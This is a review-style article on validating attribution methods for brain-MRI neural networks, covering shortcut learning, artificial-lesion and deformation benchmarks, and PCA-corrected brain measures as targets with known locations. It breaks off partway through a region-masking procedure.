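# Validating attribution methods for brain-imaging models with measured brain phenotypes

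## Brain scans, attribution maps and the missing right answer

Neural networks can estimate a person's age from a brain scan, or separate scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people, but they output only a number or a label, with no explanation. An attribution method tries to explain the prediction by scoring every point of the scan for its contribution, so that researchers can see where the high scores are. The many existing methods can give quite different results for the same network and scan, and for most tasks nobody knows which result is right. One way to test them is to train a network to predict something with a known location in the brain, such as the size of a single structure, and check whether the high scores are in that location.

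The images are structural MRI scans, which are three-dimensional pictures of the brain's anatomy, not its activity. A scan consists of small cubes called voxels, each with a single brightness value. Much of the work on this subject uses scans from the UK Biobank, a British health study that has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers. The study's software aligns each brain to a standard grid of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, each one millimetre on a side. This gives about 7.2 million values, many of them for the empty space around the brain. The network takes in all of these values and outputs an age, such as 63 for a woman of 58, which researchers call her brain age.

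*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, as an array with the same dimensions as the input that can be laid over it to show what explains the prediction. In the paper's example, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs they had picked so that the wolves always stood in snow. The classifier had good accuracy, but the attribution map marked the snow behind the animal.

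An imaging-derived phenotype (IDP) is a number that software computes from a scan without using a trained predictor of age or disease. Examples include the volume of the left caudate, a curved structure deep in the brain, and the average thickness of one fold of the cortex. IDPs matter here because each one measures a specific part of the brain, whereas Alzheimer's disease has no single location.

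### Why nobody has the right map

For a photograph of a dog, the dog's outline is a sensible guess at the right attribution map, though a model may rely on the background instead, such as snow. There is no comparable guess for brain scans. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of attribution methods on about 45,000 UK Biobank participants, lists the obstacles. Scans contain no standard objects to outline, the features of interest are often faint and spread out, distant regions vary together, and brains differ considerably between people. White matter lesions, small areas of damaged tissue that become more common with age, appear in different places in different people, so the right map would have to change from scan to scan.

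The correlation between regions probably does the most harm. Head size, ageing and shared tissue properties push many measurements up or down at once. Siegel and colleagues looked for voxels whose brightness correlated significantly with the volume of the left hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Only 11% of those voxels lay in or just around the hippocampus, and ordinary training does not stop a network from using the other 89%.

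Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues discuss trying to understand a network by looking directly at its weights. In one well-known image classifier, the first-layer filters are large enough to display as small coloured patterns, and a person can make some sense of them. Displaying the filters of deeper layers can mislead, because nonlinear steps come between the weights and the image. The number of parameters is also a problem. A brain-scan network that its designers had deliberately shrunk, to stop it memorising its training data, still had 0.3 million adjustable parameters.

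Researchers usually have no correct attribution map to compare against, so they mostly judge maps by looking at them. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reviewed 75 studies and noted that a ground truth for explanations is typically unavailable. A scoping review from October 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, still found that most studies relied on visual inspection or expert interpretation, with few formal measurements. The lack of validated approaches is also the stated reason for *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a University of Tübingen project running from 2026 to 2028.

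### A wrong map or an unexpected model

Suppose a network accurately predicts the volume of the hippocampus, but its attribution map marks the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain. The attribution method may be wrong, or the network may really be using the ventricles. Ventricles tend to widen as brain tissue shrinks, so their size can help predict hippocampal volume. They are also large and stand out sharply on a scan, whereas the hippocampus is small and folded. Siegel and colleagues think a typical network might well use the ventricles this way, especially with limited training data, but they do not demonstrate a network doing so.

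In that case the ventricles would be a proxy feature, meaning something outside the target structure that correlates with the target and lets a model predict it indirectly. The map would then be correct, and the surprising thing would be the network's reliance on the ventricles. But the map looks the same whether the network relies on the ventricles or the attribution method has highlighted them by mistake.

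Some networks do rely on unintended cues. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. The first version of the paper was titled *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and the psychologist who showed that it was responding to subtle cues from the people around it. They used 990 scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls, matched for age and sex, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research collection.

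They then varied how they prepared the images. Most studies first strip the skull, using software that deletes everything outside the brain and leaves it on a black background with a new, sharp edge. The group trained networks with and without this step. They also made black-and-white versions of every scan by applying a brightness threshold, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each of the eight resulting versions of the data and averaged the accuracy.

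| Brightness information kept | Whole head | Skull stripped |
|---|---|---|
| All grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold at 13.75% of white matter brightness | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Converting the skull-stripped scans to black and white, which discards nearly all the brightness information, lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Stripping the skull while keeping all grey levels raised it by about ten. The attribution maps for the stripped scans also stayed fairly similar after the conversion. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and shape, particularly the brain contours that skull-stripping introduces.

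The accuracy figures are the strong part of this evidence because they do not depend on any attribution method, and they show that shape is enough for the classification. It is harder to say whether the useful shape is an artefact. Alzheimer's disease does change the shape of the brain, and the group chose thresholds that would preserve the pattern of shrinkage. Stripping the skull could also improve accuracy simply by removing irrelevant material. The conclusion that the useful shape is the edge left by the software therefore depends partly on the maps. All of those came from one method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers to the voxels. If LRP tends to overemphasise sharp edges, it could have produced some of the contour in the maps.

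Independent work gives some support to the group's reading. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks use brain shape when they classify scans from different databases. Tinauer's group had already warned, in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, that stripping creates new edges that a network might use, and that the stripping software can behave differently on patients and controls.

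The same problem arises with an autism classifier, but with less evidence to go on. In *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025), the strongest signal in the attribution maps follows the outer boundary of the cortex. The paper acknowledges that this may partly reflect skull-stripping, alignment or resampling. The pattern could come from a real difference in the cortex, from the preparation of the images, or from a fault in the attribution method, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

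Some cues have no anatomical location. *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* reports that ignoring the strength of the scanner's magnet can bias deep-learning predictions on ADNI scans. It is hard to say what a correct map would look like for a network that had learned to use field strength. Tinauer and colleagues used only 3-tesla scanners, which rules out differences in field strength as a cue.

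### One model, two opposite accounts

Siegel and colleagues use multiple sclerosis (MS), in which the lateral ventricles are often enlarged, to show how much can depend on the choice of attribution method. Brain-age models tend to overestimate the age of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. The standard explanation is that disease damage looks enough like ageing to raise the estimate. If so, comparing attribution maps between patients and healthy people should show which damage is responsible.

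The group trained a 3D ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, to predict age from T2-weighted scans, a type of MRI on which white matter lesions appear bright. The 26,686 people in the training set had no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. The group then applied the network to 142 people with MS and to healthy controls matched on sex, age, education, household income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. They computed a map for every person with each attribution method they were comparing. They kept only the positive scores, those that raised the predicted age, because they wanted to know why patients look old. After smoothing the maps and putting them on a common scale, they tested whether the score at each voxel differed between patients and controls, adjusting for age and sex and correcting for the very large number of tests.

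The methods disagreed about the area around the lateral ventricles. LRP, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation scored it higher in patients than in controls, along with the corpus callosum (the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres) and nearby white matter. This would mean that the network treats enlarged ventricles as a sign of age, which is the standard explanation. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient scored the same area lower in patients, which would mean that the network has learned to discount damage from the disease when it estimates age. Siegel and colleagues suggest that it could have learned this from people in the training set with undiagnosed MS, but they do not test the idea.

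A second network, trained from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order, reproduced the split. Keeping negative as well as positive scores gave similar patterns, as did adjusting for the predicted age. In individual patients too, LRP consistently marks the ventricles, while SmoothGrad highlights little or nothing around them.

Siegel and colleagues write that the two explanations "cannot both be true". That is right if both kinds of map are supposed to show what the network relied on, which is how people normally read them. But SmoothGrad may not always show this, because it starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a voxel changed slightly. Munroe and colleagues describe the known problem that gradients can fall close to zero where the output has stopped responding to further change, even if the feature matters a great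 deal. Very large ventricles might have that effect. However, DeepLift, which compares the scan with a reference image and does not rely on the local slope alone, supported the same explanation as SmoothGrad, so this problem is unlikely to be the full explanation.

An expert could not settle the matter by looking at the maps, because opposite results can each have a plausible biological explanation. Ventricles widen both with normal ageing and in MS, so a map that highlights them seems reasonable. A map that plays them down in patients also seems reasonable, because the network may have learned to tell disease from age.

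Taking a majority vote among methods does not help much either. *MAC-Net* (2026), a study that predicts cognitive ability from scans of brain activity, found that three attribution methods agreed very closely on which features mattered most, but it cautions that this does not establish biological validity. The three methods were closely related and used the same all-zero reference point, so they could easily share a mistake. In the MS case, the result of the vote would depend on which methods someone happened to include.

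### Plausible and faithful, target and model

A map is plausible if it matches what experts expect, and faithful if it matches what the model used. Judging maps by plausibility alone can favor the worse method. The wolf classifier used the snow, but a map that marked the wolf would have looked more plausible than one that marked the snow. Similarly, if Tinauer's networks did rely on the edge of the brain, a map that marked the hippocampus instead would have been unfaithful, yet most neurologists would have found it plausible.

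Expert knowledge has another limit as a standard for judging attribution maps, because even a good model may not use every diseased region. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only a few regions, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance. A faithful map will leave the other regions blank, even though they may be just as diseased.

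Researchers can test a map's faithfulness without knowing the right answer. The usual test, as Munroe and colleagues describe it, is to blank out the highest-scoring parts of the image and measure how much worse the prediction gets. A large drop suggests that the map found something the model used. But a brain image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may get worse because the image is strange, which can make the test a misleading measure of the map.

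A stronger test needs ground truth, meaning the set of voxels that a correct map should mark. The term has two senses that are easy to confuse. Ground truth about the target is a matter of anatomy. If the target is the volume of the left caudate, for example, a brain atlas gives the location. Ground truth about the model is the set of voxels that a particular trained network used. Attribution methods are meant to identify those voxels, but researchers can usually obtain only the ground truth about the target.

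The voxels a network uses can differ from those that carry information about the target, in either direction. A network may predict a structure through a proxy feature and ignore the structure itself. It may also use voxels that carry no information about the target. For example, a patch of tissue may indicate only how bright the scan is, which helps the network correct the signal from another region. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) challenge the field's assumption that whatever a method marks as important must contain information about the target. They conclude that explanations follow how much a feature stands out, not how informative it is for the task.

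A fair test of attribution methods needs a task in which knowing the target's location also reveals what the network must have used. Some groups create such a task by inserting artificial lesions into the scans. Siegel and colleagues use unaltered scans and train networks to predict imaging-derived phenotypes (IDPs) from which they have removed the variation shared with the rest of the brain.

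## Known answers from altered images

The older way to get ground truth is to alter real scans at chosen locations and make the label depend only on the alteration. Researchers then train a network to predict the label and check whether its attribution maps mark the altered voxels. They assign the alterations to scans at random, so a person's age, head size or ventricle width cannot predict the label, apart from small coincidences in the sample. This removes the proxy features that make a map for the hippocampus so hard to judge. A network that predicts the label correctly on new scans must be using the altered voxels, at least in part.

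### The same lesions on two backgrounds

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, tried a simple version with two-dimensional images. Images in one class had no lesions, while those in the other had two small round lesions, each ten pixels across, in the upper half of the brain. The group put identical lesions on real MRI slices and on Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated texture, cut to the outline of a brain. They trained the same kind of network on 42,000 images with each background. On average, it classified 98.3% of new images correctly with the noise background and 94.2% with the MRI background.

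They then scored eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions. The two sets differed only in their backgrounds, but this changed which methods did well. The basic form of LRP scored well on MRI slices and less well on noise, while PatternNet did the reverse. The plain gradient did fairly well on both. Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet often reproduced the background instead of highlighting the lesions.

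One of the three scores, the area under the ROC curve, was nearly useless. Here it is the chance that a map ranks a random lesion pixel above a random background pixel. Almost every method scored high, including methods whose maps looked poor, because the lesions cover only about 160 of the 26,880 pixels in an image. A map that ranked 5% of the background above the lesions would still score 0.95, although about 1,300 background pixels would come ahead of the 160 lesion pixels.

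In the class without lesions, some methods, including the plain gradient, marked lesions that did not exist. The group could not score those maps because there was no true lesion location to compare them with. They suggested putting lesions in both classes.

### The artificial-lesion benchmark

In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to every image in their benchmark, and the network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The backgrounds are horizontal slices from T1-weighted scans, a common type of structural MRI. The scans are of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. The group kept slices that were less than 55% black and padded or cropped them to 270 × 270 pixels.

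They made the lesions as follows:

1. Fill a 256 × 256 image with random noise and blur it, so that neighbouring pixels merge into blobs.
2. Turn it black and white, using a standard algorithm (Otsu's method) to choose the threshold.
3. Shave pixels off the edges of the blobs, remove small specks, and shave the edges again, which gives more irregular shapes.
4. Measure the compactness of each separate blob and keep the very round and the very irregular ones.
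5. Add a two-pixel margin and blur the edges slightly.
6. Place three to five lesions of one type at random positions in the brain, without overlap, and multiply them into the slice.

Compactness compares a blob's area *A* with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter *p*:

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1, and every other shape has less. Regular lesions had to be above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4, and the group discarded everything in between. By these limits, a square, at 0.79, is not round enough to count as regular, and a rectangle counts as irregular only if it is nearly six times as long as it is wide. The group also drew the same lesions on a black image, which gives the ground truth for each slice.

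Their main question was about pre-training, or training a network on one task with plenty of data before adapting it to another. They used two versions of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier. One was pre-trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other to tell women from men on 24,924 of the brain slices, without lesions. The group then retrained both versions on lesion images made from scans of other people. They varied how much of the network they retrained in five steps, from only the first block of layers to the whole network, and froze the remaining layers. For each step, they trained 15 networks from different random seeds and kept the few most accurate.

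To score a map, they counted the lesion pixels in the image, took the same number of highest-scoring pixels from the map, and calculated the share that lay inside the lesions. If the lesions cover 600 pixels and 420 of the map's top 600 are inside them, the score is 0.7. A random map would score below 0.01, because 600 pixels are less than 1% of the image. For comparison, they also scored maps from an untrained network and from two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which detect sharp changes in brightness and do not use the network.

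### How well the maps found the lesions

All the networks were more than 90% accurate, except those with only the first block retrained. Each method's maps ranged from very good to very poor. Wrong predictions cannot explain the poor maps, because the group scored only the 2,371 test images that every network classified correctly. A decent average score is therefore weak evidence that the map for a particular patient is right.

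The ImageNet networks were more accurate, and more accurate networks tended to have better maps. But among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain slices consistently had better maps. When only the first one or two blocks were retrained, the ImageNet networks had worse maps under every method. Oliveira and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that a network's first layers learn features useful for any kind of image. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design they describe, in which these networks' first layers were retrained and their deeper layers stayed frozen. The deeper layers seem more likely to be the cause.

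It is also unclear whether the ImageNet networks had worse maps because the attribution methods failed on them or because the networks used more of the background. The lesion mask cannot distinguish these explanations, because it marks where the lesion is and not which parts of the image the network used.

The paper shows its map scores only as plots. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give numbers for a smaller version of the benchmark in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, where they used it to test a correction for suppressor variables. They shrank the slices to 128 × 128 pixels and trained a small convolutional network that was over 90% accurate. The table shows how much of each map's total score fell outside the lesions and how far, on average, the score would have to move to match the lesion mask, as a percentage of the image's diagonal.

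| Method | Score outside the lesions | Distance to move |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 89.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepLift | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| Plain gradient | 93.3% | 12.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 93.3% | 12.4% |
| Sobel edge filter | 95.0% | 13.7% |
| Laplace edge filter | 95.6% | 13.1% |

The best method put only about a tenth of its score inside the lesions, roughly twice as much as an edge filter that doesn't use the network. A distance of 10.1% is about 18 pixels. The maps may look better in practice than these figures suggest, because thousands of faint scores across the brain add up, while a reader would mostly notice the brightest spots. But even when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the highest scores, the gradient-based methods placed them correctly only about half the time.

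Some apparent errors in the maps may not be errors, because all the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape and a network could decide the class from one of them and ignore the rest. Oliveira's group found that maps generally missed some lesions. In *EXACT*, a proposal for a shared benchmarking platform, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a model that uses only part of the ground truth is just as correct as one that uses all of it.

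The choice of score matters a lot. Suppose a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses only one. A perfectly faithful map marks only that lesion, so only a quarter of the top pixels are sure to be in the right place, and the map could score as low as about 0.25 on Oliveira's measure. The same map would get a perfect score on a measure of how much of the total attribution lies inside the lesions.

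Oliveira and colleagues point out that background pixels may also act as suppressor variables. The lesions are multiplied into the slice, so the tissue underneath still affects their brightness, and the surrounding tissue may help the network correct for that.

### A simulated disease that changes shape

Many brain diseases mainly shrink or reshape structures, which inserting a lesion does not imitate. Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, simulated a disease by deforming the anatomy in brain scans. They used 3,841 three-dimensional T1-weighted scans of 1,289 people, 459 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They randomly assigned each person to the simulated disease or the control group, so whether someone had Parkinson's was unrelated to the label the network had to predict.

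Each scan in the disease group then got one of two changes, chosen at random. One shrank the white matter of the cerebellum, and the other deformed the right ventricle. The researchers used two changes because real diseases vary between patients. Both were smooth warps based on a Gaussian, applied at fixed coordinates in the aligned scans. A classifier trained on the resulting dataset was 99.8% accurate on test scans. The same architecture reached only 77.9% when trained to detect real Parkinson's disease.

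Arudkar's group wanted to test a counterfactual method, which explains a prediction by changing the scan until the classifier gives a different answer. An attribution map can mark the cerebellum, but it cannot show whether the classifier responded to its size, its brightness or its texture. The counterfactual method allows only changes of shape, and it works like this:

1. A second network, the generator, receives a scan and the label that the classifier should be made to give.
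2. It outputs a displacement field, which specifies how far and in which direction to move the tissue at each voxel. The field has to be smooth and reversible, so it cannot tear or fold the brain.
3. The group applies the field to the scan and passes the new scan to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Training adjusts the generator so that the classifier gives the intended label with small, smooth movements. A third network learns to spot generated scans, which pushes the generator towards realistic ones.

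The group can use the field to calculate how much each part of the brain grew or shrank. They also average the fields over many people to see what the classifier generally responds to.

The method changed the classification of every test scan, in both directions. This doesn't prove that it found the simulated disease, because many different changes can flip a network's classification. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers divided the brain into five large regions and applied or removed the changes one region at a time. For more than 99% of images, the changes in the region containing both simulated features were necessary and sufficient to flip the classification. The changes in the other regions were neither necessary nor sufficient. This is convincing evidence that the method found the right region, but each region is about a fifth of the brain, so the test doesn't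 show how precisely the method located the features.

For the finer match, Arudkar and colleagues compared the average maps with the simulated changes by eye and found them similar, but they give no measure of overlap. The maps for turning diseased scans into healthy ones showed both changes, while those for the reverse showed only one. This makes sense, since one change is enough to make a healthy brain look diseased.

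The average maps also worked less well than the individual ones. Applying the average change to everyone made 89.2% of healthy scans look diseased to the classifier, but only 37.7% of diseased scans look healthy. The group attributes this mainly to the variation they built in. A diseased brain has only one of the two changes, so undoing an average of both does not repair it properly.

They also ran Integrated Gradients, an ordinary attribution method, on the same classifier. Its average map marked both the deformed regions and some unaltered ones. The group suggests that the classifier may have picked up chance patterns in the training data, or that it may use healthy anatomy as a reference for judging whether something has moved. The first explanation seems unlikely to matter much, since the classifier was 99.8% accurate on new people. The second is plausible and would make the extra regions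 a correct part of the map. A third possibility is that Integrated Gradients was wrong. Knowing where the disease was is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Detecting the disease or the edit

The main objection to altered images is that the network may learn to detect the editing. For example, warping a scan requires calculating new brightness values between the old voxels, which blurs the tissue slightly. If only the diseased scans are warped, a network could learn to detect the blur instead of the shrinkage. Arudkar and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They built a second version of their method that could change brightness freely, and its average change made 83.5% of diseased scans look healthy, compared with 37.7% for the version limited to shape. One explanation they give is that the classifier had also learned cues unrelated to shape.

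This problem is less serious for a test of location than for Arudkar's group, who want to show that the classifier responded to shape. The blur is in the same place as the warp, so a good map should mark that place whichever cue the network used. Oliveira's design largely avoids the problem because both classes contain lesions made by the same procedure, so signs of editing do not reveal the class. In Budding's design, only one class has lesions, so signs of editing could reveal it.

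These results may not carry over to real anatomy. An inserted lesion is compact and clearly outlined, whereas the loss of a few percent of a structure's volume is faint and spread along its surface, so a method that finds inserted lesions well could still miss volume loss. The inserted lesions also resemble real ones only loosely. Oliveira's group modelled theirs on white matter hyperintensities, which are bright on T2-weighted scans but usually dark on the T1-weighted scans used here. Siegel and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for "unrealistic modification to the input images", so they leave the scans unaltered and construct the target instead.

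Some evidence supports this worry. In Budding's experiment, changing the background while keeping the lesions the same changed which methods did well. Gjølbye and colleagues found something similar with edge filters. On artificial images of sharp-edged blocks on smooth noise, the filters matched or beat the best attribution method, but on the brain slices they did worse than all the gradient-based methods. If rankings change this much between artificial tasks, a ranking from artificial lesions is weak evidence about which method to use for real brain shrinkage.

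The argument for altered images is that no other method gives such exact answers. Oliveira and colleagues avoided expert annotations because experts can miss real patterns that a network has found, and can mark areas that earlier studies wrongly linked to a disease. Researchers who edit an image know every pixel they changed and know that nothing else determines the label. They can also make the signal fainter or move it, and see how the attribution maps change. In real anatomy, a structure's size is correlated with the person's other traits, and researchers can only try to remove those correlations statistically.

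This seems right, and it suggests using altered images mainly to rule methods out. If a method cannot find a clear lesion in a known place, there is little reason to trust it on a subtler task, but finding the lesion is much weaker evidence that the method will work on such a task.

### What each kind of alteration can test

Lesions are the better test of precise location. They have a definite boundary, so a map can be scored pixel by pixel. They also appear in a different place in each image, so a method cannot score well by marking the same area every time. But good scores on lesions are little evidence that a method can detect a change in the size or shape of a normal structure.

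Warps can test that, and also whether an explanation identifies the kind of change as well as its place. But their ground truth is less exact. A Gaussian warp fades out gradually, so someone has to decide where the changed region ends. Moving tissue within a uniform area barely alters the image, so most of the visible evidence is at the boundaries of structures. Since Arudkar's group always applied the warps at the same coordinates, a map could look right without following the individual's anatomy.

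*DisMorph* (2026), a study of how to measure brain shrinkage despite scanner distortions, creates more realistic warps. It uses a biophysical model to change the volume of specific structures by set amounts. In its mildest group, the ventricles grow by about 2% a year while the hippocampus and amygdala shrink by about 1%. The study does not test attribution methods, but scans like these could test them on a much fainter and more realistic signal, with the amount of change in each structure still known.

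## Turning a brain measure into a target with a known location

Siegel and colleagues leave the scans unedited and train a network to predict a measure of a single structure, such as the volume of the left caudate. The network therefore has no edits to detect, and the attribution methods are tested on the same faint, blurry anatomy as in a real study.

Before the volume can serve as a test, the group has to remove the part that a network could predict from the rest of the brain. A companion manuscript, in the same file as the benchmark, explains how they do this and how they checked that it worked.

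### How software measures a structure

*Brain Imaging Documentation* (Smith, Alfaro-Almagro and Miller, 2024) describes the automated pipeline that UK Biobank uses to compute its IDPs. The pipeline removes the parts of each scan outside the brain, sorts the rest into tissue types and outputs the measurements. It mostly uses the software packages FSL and FreeSurfer. The IDPs range from the volume of the whole brain to the strength of the connection between two particular regions. Scans that are incomplete or badly spoiled by artefacts get no IDPs.

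All ten measures that Siegel and colleagues chose come from FreeSurfer. For structures deep in the brain, the program labels each voxel as caudate, hippocampus and so on. A structure's volume is the space taken up by the voxels with its label, and its mean intensity is the average brightness of those voxels. For the cortex, the program models the inner and outer surfaces of the grey matter as two sheets and divides them into folds using the Destrieux atlas, a standard map of the brain's ridges and grooves. A fold's thickness is the average distance between the sheets, and its area is the area of the inner sheet.

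Another program would give somewhat different numbers. Tustison, Yassa and colleagues (2023), in *ANTsX neuroimaging-derived structural phenotypes of UK Biobank*, compared FSL, FreeSurfer and ANTsX measurements of the same 40,796 people. They point out that even a measure defined the same way in every package, such as hippocampal volume, can differ between them. They consider each program biased in its own way, because someone had to decide where to place an ambiguous boundary, which model to fit and which settings to use. In their view, a difference between two programs does not mean that either is inaccurate.

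Scanner settings also matter. Liu, Priovoulos and colleagues report in *Synthetic Image-Derived Phenotypes Using Physics-based Simulations* that subcortical volumes vary widely between scanning protocols. UK Biobank limits both problems by running one pipeline on all its scans and using identical scanners at its three imaging centres.

The target is therefore FreeSurfer's measurement of left caudate volume, and a network that predicts it well has learned to reproduce FreeSurfer's measurements. Suppose FreeSurfer draws the edge of the caudate slightly further out when the tissue next to it is bright. The brightness of that tissue would then affect the measured volume, and a faithful map could reasonably mark it. This probably matters little for structures with clear edges, but it is one reason to allow a small margin around the structure when scoring a map.

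### Why the raw measure fails

Siegel and colleagues attribute the correlation between a raw IDP and the rest of the brain to scanner effects, as well as head size and ageing. The left hippocampus is not the only structure whose IDP correlates with voxels far outside it. For the area of the left gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, only 6% of the significantly correlated voxels were in the region around the fold. Even for the left lateral ventricle, which is much larger, the share was only 42%.

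Networks predict the raw measures well, but their accuracy doesn't show where they find the information. The group reports accuracy as R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the network does no better than guessing the average for everyone. For the raw volume of the brain stem, the network reached 0.99, but it could have measured the brain stem directly or inferred part of the answer from head size.

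The group estimates the shared variation from the other brain measures, without having to know its causes. Adjusting each IDP for head size, age and other known influences would be simpler, but it would remove only the influences that researchers have identified and measured.

### Subtracting what the rest of the brain predicts

The correction has five steps:

1. Collect other brain measures. For a target below the cortex, the group starts with 99 subcortical IDPs. For a cortical target, it starts with 444 cortical IDPs.
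2. Drop the target's own family. If the target is the volume of the left hippocampus, they drop the volume and mean intensity of the hippocampus on both sides.
3. Run a principal component analysis (PCA) on the remaining measures.
4. Regress the raw IDP on the first *K* components, which means finding the weighted sum of them that best predicts it.
5. Subtract the prediction from the raw value. The remainder, or residual, is the corrected IDP.

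PCA replaces a large set of overlapping measures with uncorrelated ones called principal components, each a weighted sum of the original measures. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With brain volumes, the first component would typically reflect overall size, because most parts of a big brain are big. The group standardises every measure beforehand, so that a volume in thousands of cubic millimetres does not outweigh a thickness of two or three millimetres.

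Step 2 is needed because a person's left and right hippocampus are usually similar in size, so the right one predicts the left one well. Without this step, the correction would subtract that prediction and remove much of what is specific to the hippocampus.

Write $y_i$ for the raw IDP of person $i$, and $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$ for that person's scores on the first *K* components. The corrected IDP is

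$$c_i = y_i - \left(\hat\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\beta_k z_{ik}\right)$$

where the regression supplies the weights $\hat\beta$. The part in brackets is the value one would expect for this person, given the rest of their brain. A positive $c_i$ means that the structure is larger than expected (or thicker, or brighter), and a negative one means that it is smaller.

This invented example has two people and two components, one for brain size and one for ageing. Suppose the regression gives the left hippocampus an expected volume of 3,900 mm³, plus 250 mm³ for each point of the size score and minus 150 mm³ for each point of the ageing score.

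| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw volume | 4,200 mm³ | 3,650 mm³ |
| Size score | +2 | −1 |
| Ageing score | 0 | +1 |
| Expected volume | 4,400 mm³ | 3,500 mm³ |
| Corrected value | −200 mm³ | +150 mm³ |

Person A has the larger hippocampus but the smaller corrected value, because one would expect an even larger hippocampus in a brain that size. Person B's hippocampus is small, but larger than one would expect in a small, aged brain. A network that predicted the corrected value from head size would rank these two people in the wrong order.

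Real components are harder to interpret than these two because each mixes dozens or hundreds of measures. The corrected IDP is also more abstract than the raw one. Someone whose whole brain has shrunk evenly may get a corrected value near zero, even though their hippocampus has lost tissue. Siegel and colleagues advise some caution about the corrected IDP's clinical meaning. This matters less for testing attribution methods, because the target only has to be local and learnable.

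The regression guarantees only that, among the people used to fit it, the corrected IDP has no linear correlation with any of the *K* components. The corrected IDP could still be related to them nonlinearly, or correlate with something that the other measures do not capture. For example, the set for a cortical target contains only cortical measures, so the correction removes the influence of the ventricles only as far as those measures reflect it.

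Because the set excludes the target's family, including the right hippocampus, the target for the left hippocampus keeps any size variation that the two hippocampi share but that does not show up elsewhere in the brain. The right hippocampus could then be a proxy feature, which would be a problem because a map that marked both sides would look like a typical artefact.

### How much to remove

The number of components, *K*, determines how strict the correction is. If *K* is too small, the target still depends on the whole brain, but if it is too large, the regression starts to remove the local signal as well, leaving little for the network to learn.

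The group chose *K* by eye. They raised it in steps of five, or one at a time for the intensity targets on which they first developed the method. At each step they made a correlation map, which shows where in the brain voxel brightness correlates with the corrected IDP. The maps used 5,000 slightly smoothed scans at half the usual resolution, with a significance threshold corrected for the number of voxels. They kept the value of *K* that best confined the correlations to the target structure.

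The mean intensity of the right pallidum, a small structure next to the putamen, shows how this works. With no correction, correlated voxels cover much of the brain. After three components they begin to gather around the pallidum, and after 15 they lie tightly within it. The companion manuscript is inconsistent about how many components are needed. Its illustration presents 15 as enough for precise localisation, but its results table gives 75 as optimal. The extra 60 may have improved something the illustration does not show, but the number was chosen by eye, so there is no criterion to check it against. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is subjective and suggest that later work find a quantitative rule.

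The companion manuscript describes the correction as removing global effects. That description fits the brain stem, with 15 components, better than the gyrus rectus, with 425. The cortical set has fewer than 444 measures once the target's family is excluded, so 425 components are nearly all there are, and the last few hundred do not describe anything global. Removing them all subtracts almost everything that a linear model could predict about the gyrus rectus from every other fold of the cortex. This is a good way to get a local target, but it does little to show how strongly global influences act on that fold. The manuscript suggests that cortical measures need more components because global influences on them are stronger. Another possible reason is that the cortical set is more than four times as large, which spreads the same shared variation over more components.

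### Training a network without the region

A correlation map tests one voxel at a time, whereas a network can combine millions of faint clues. The group therefore ran a second check, a region-masking test, which asks whether a network can predict the corrected IDP when it cannot see the structure at all:

1. Take the target region from the atlas and widen it by a margin, because much of the information about a structure's volume lies at its edge.
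2. Set every voxel in the widened region to zero, in all the scans.
3. Train a new network on the masked scans, with the same architecture and training procedure as before.
4. Measure its R² on masked scans of people it has not seen.
5. Compare this with the R² of the network trained on complete scans.

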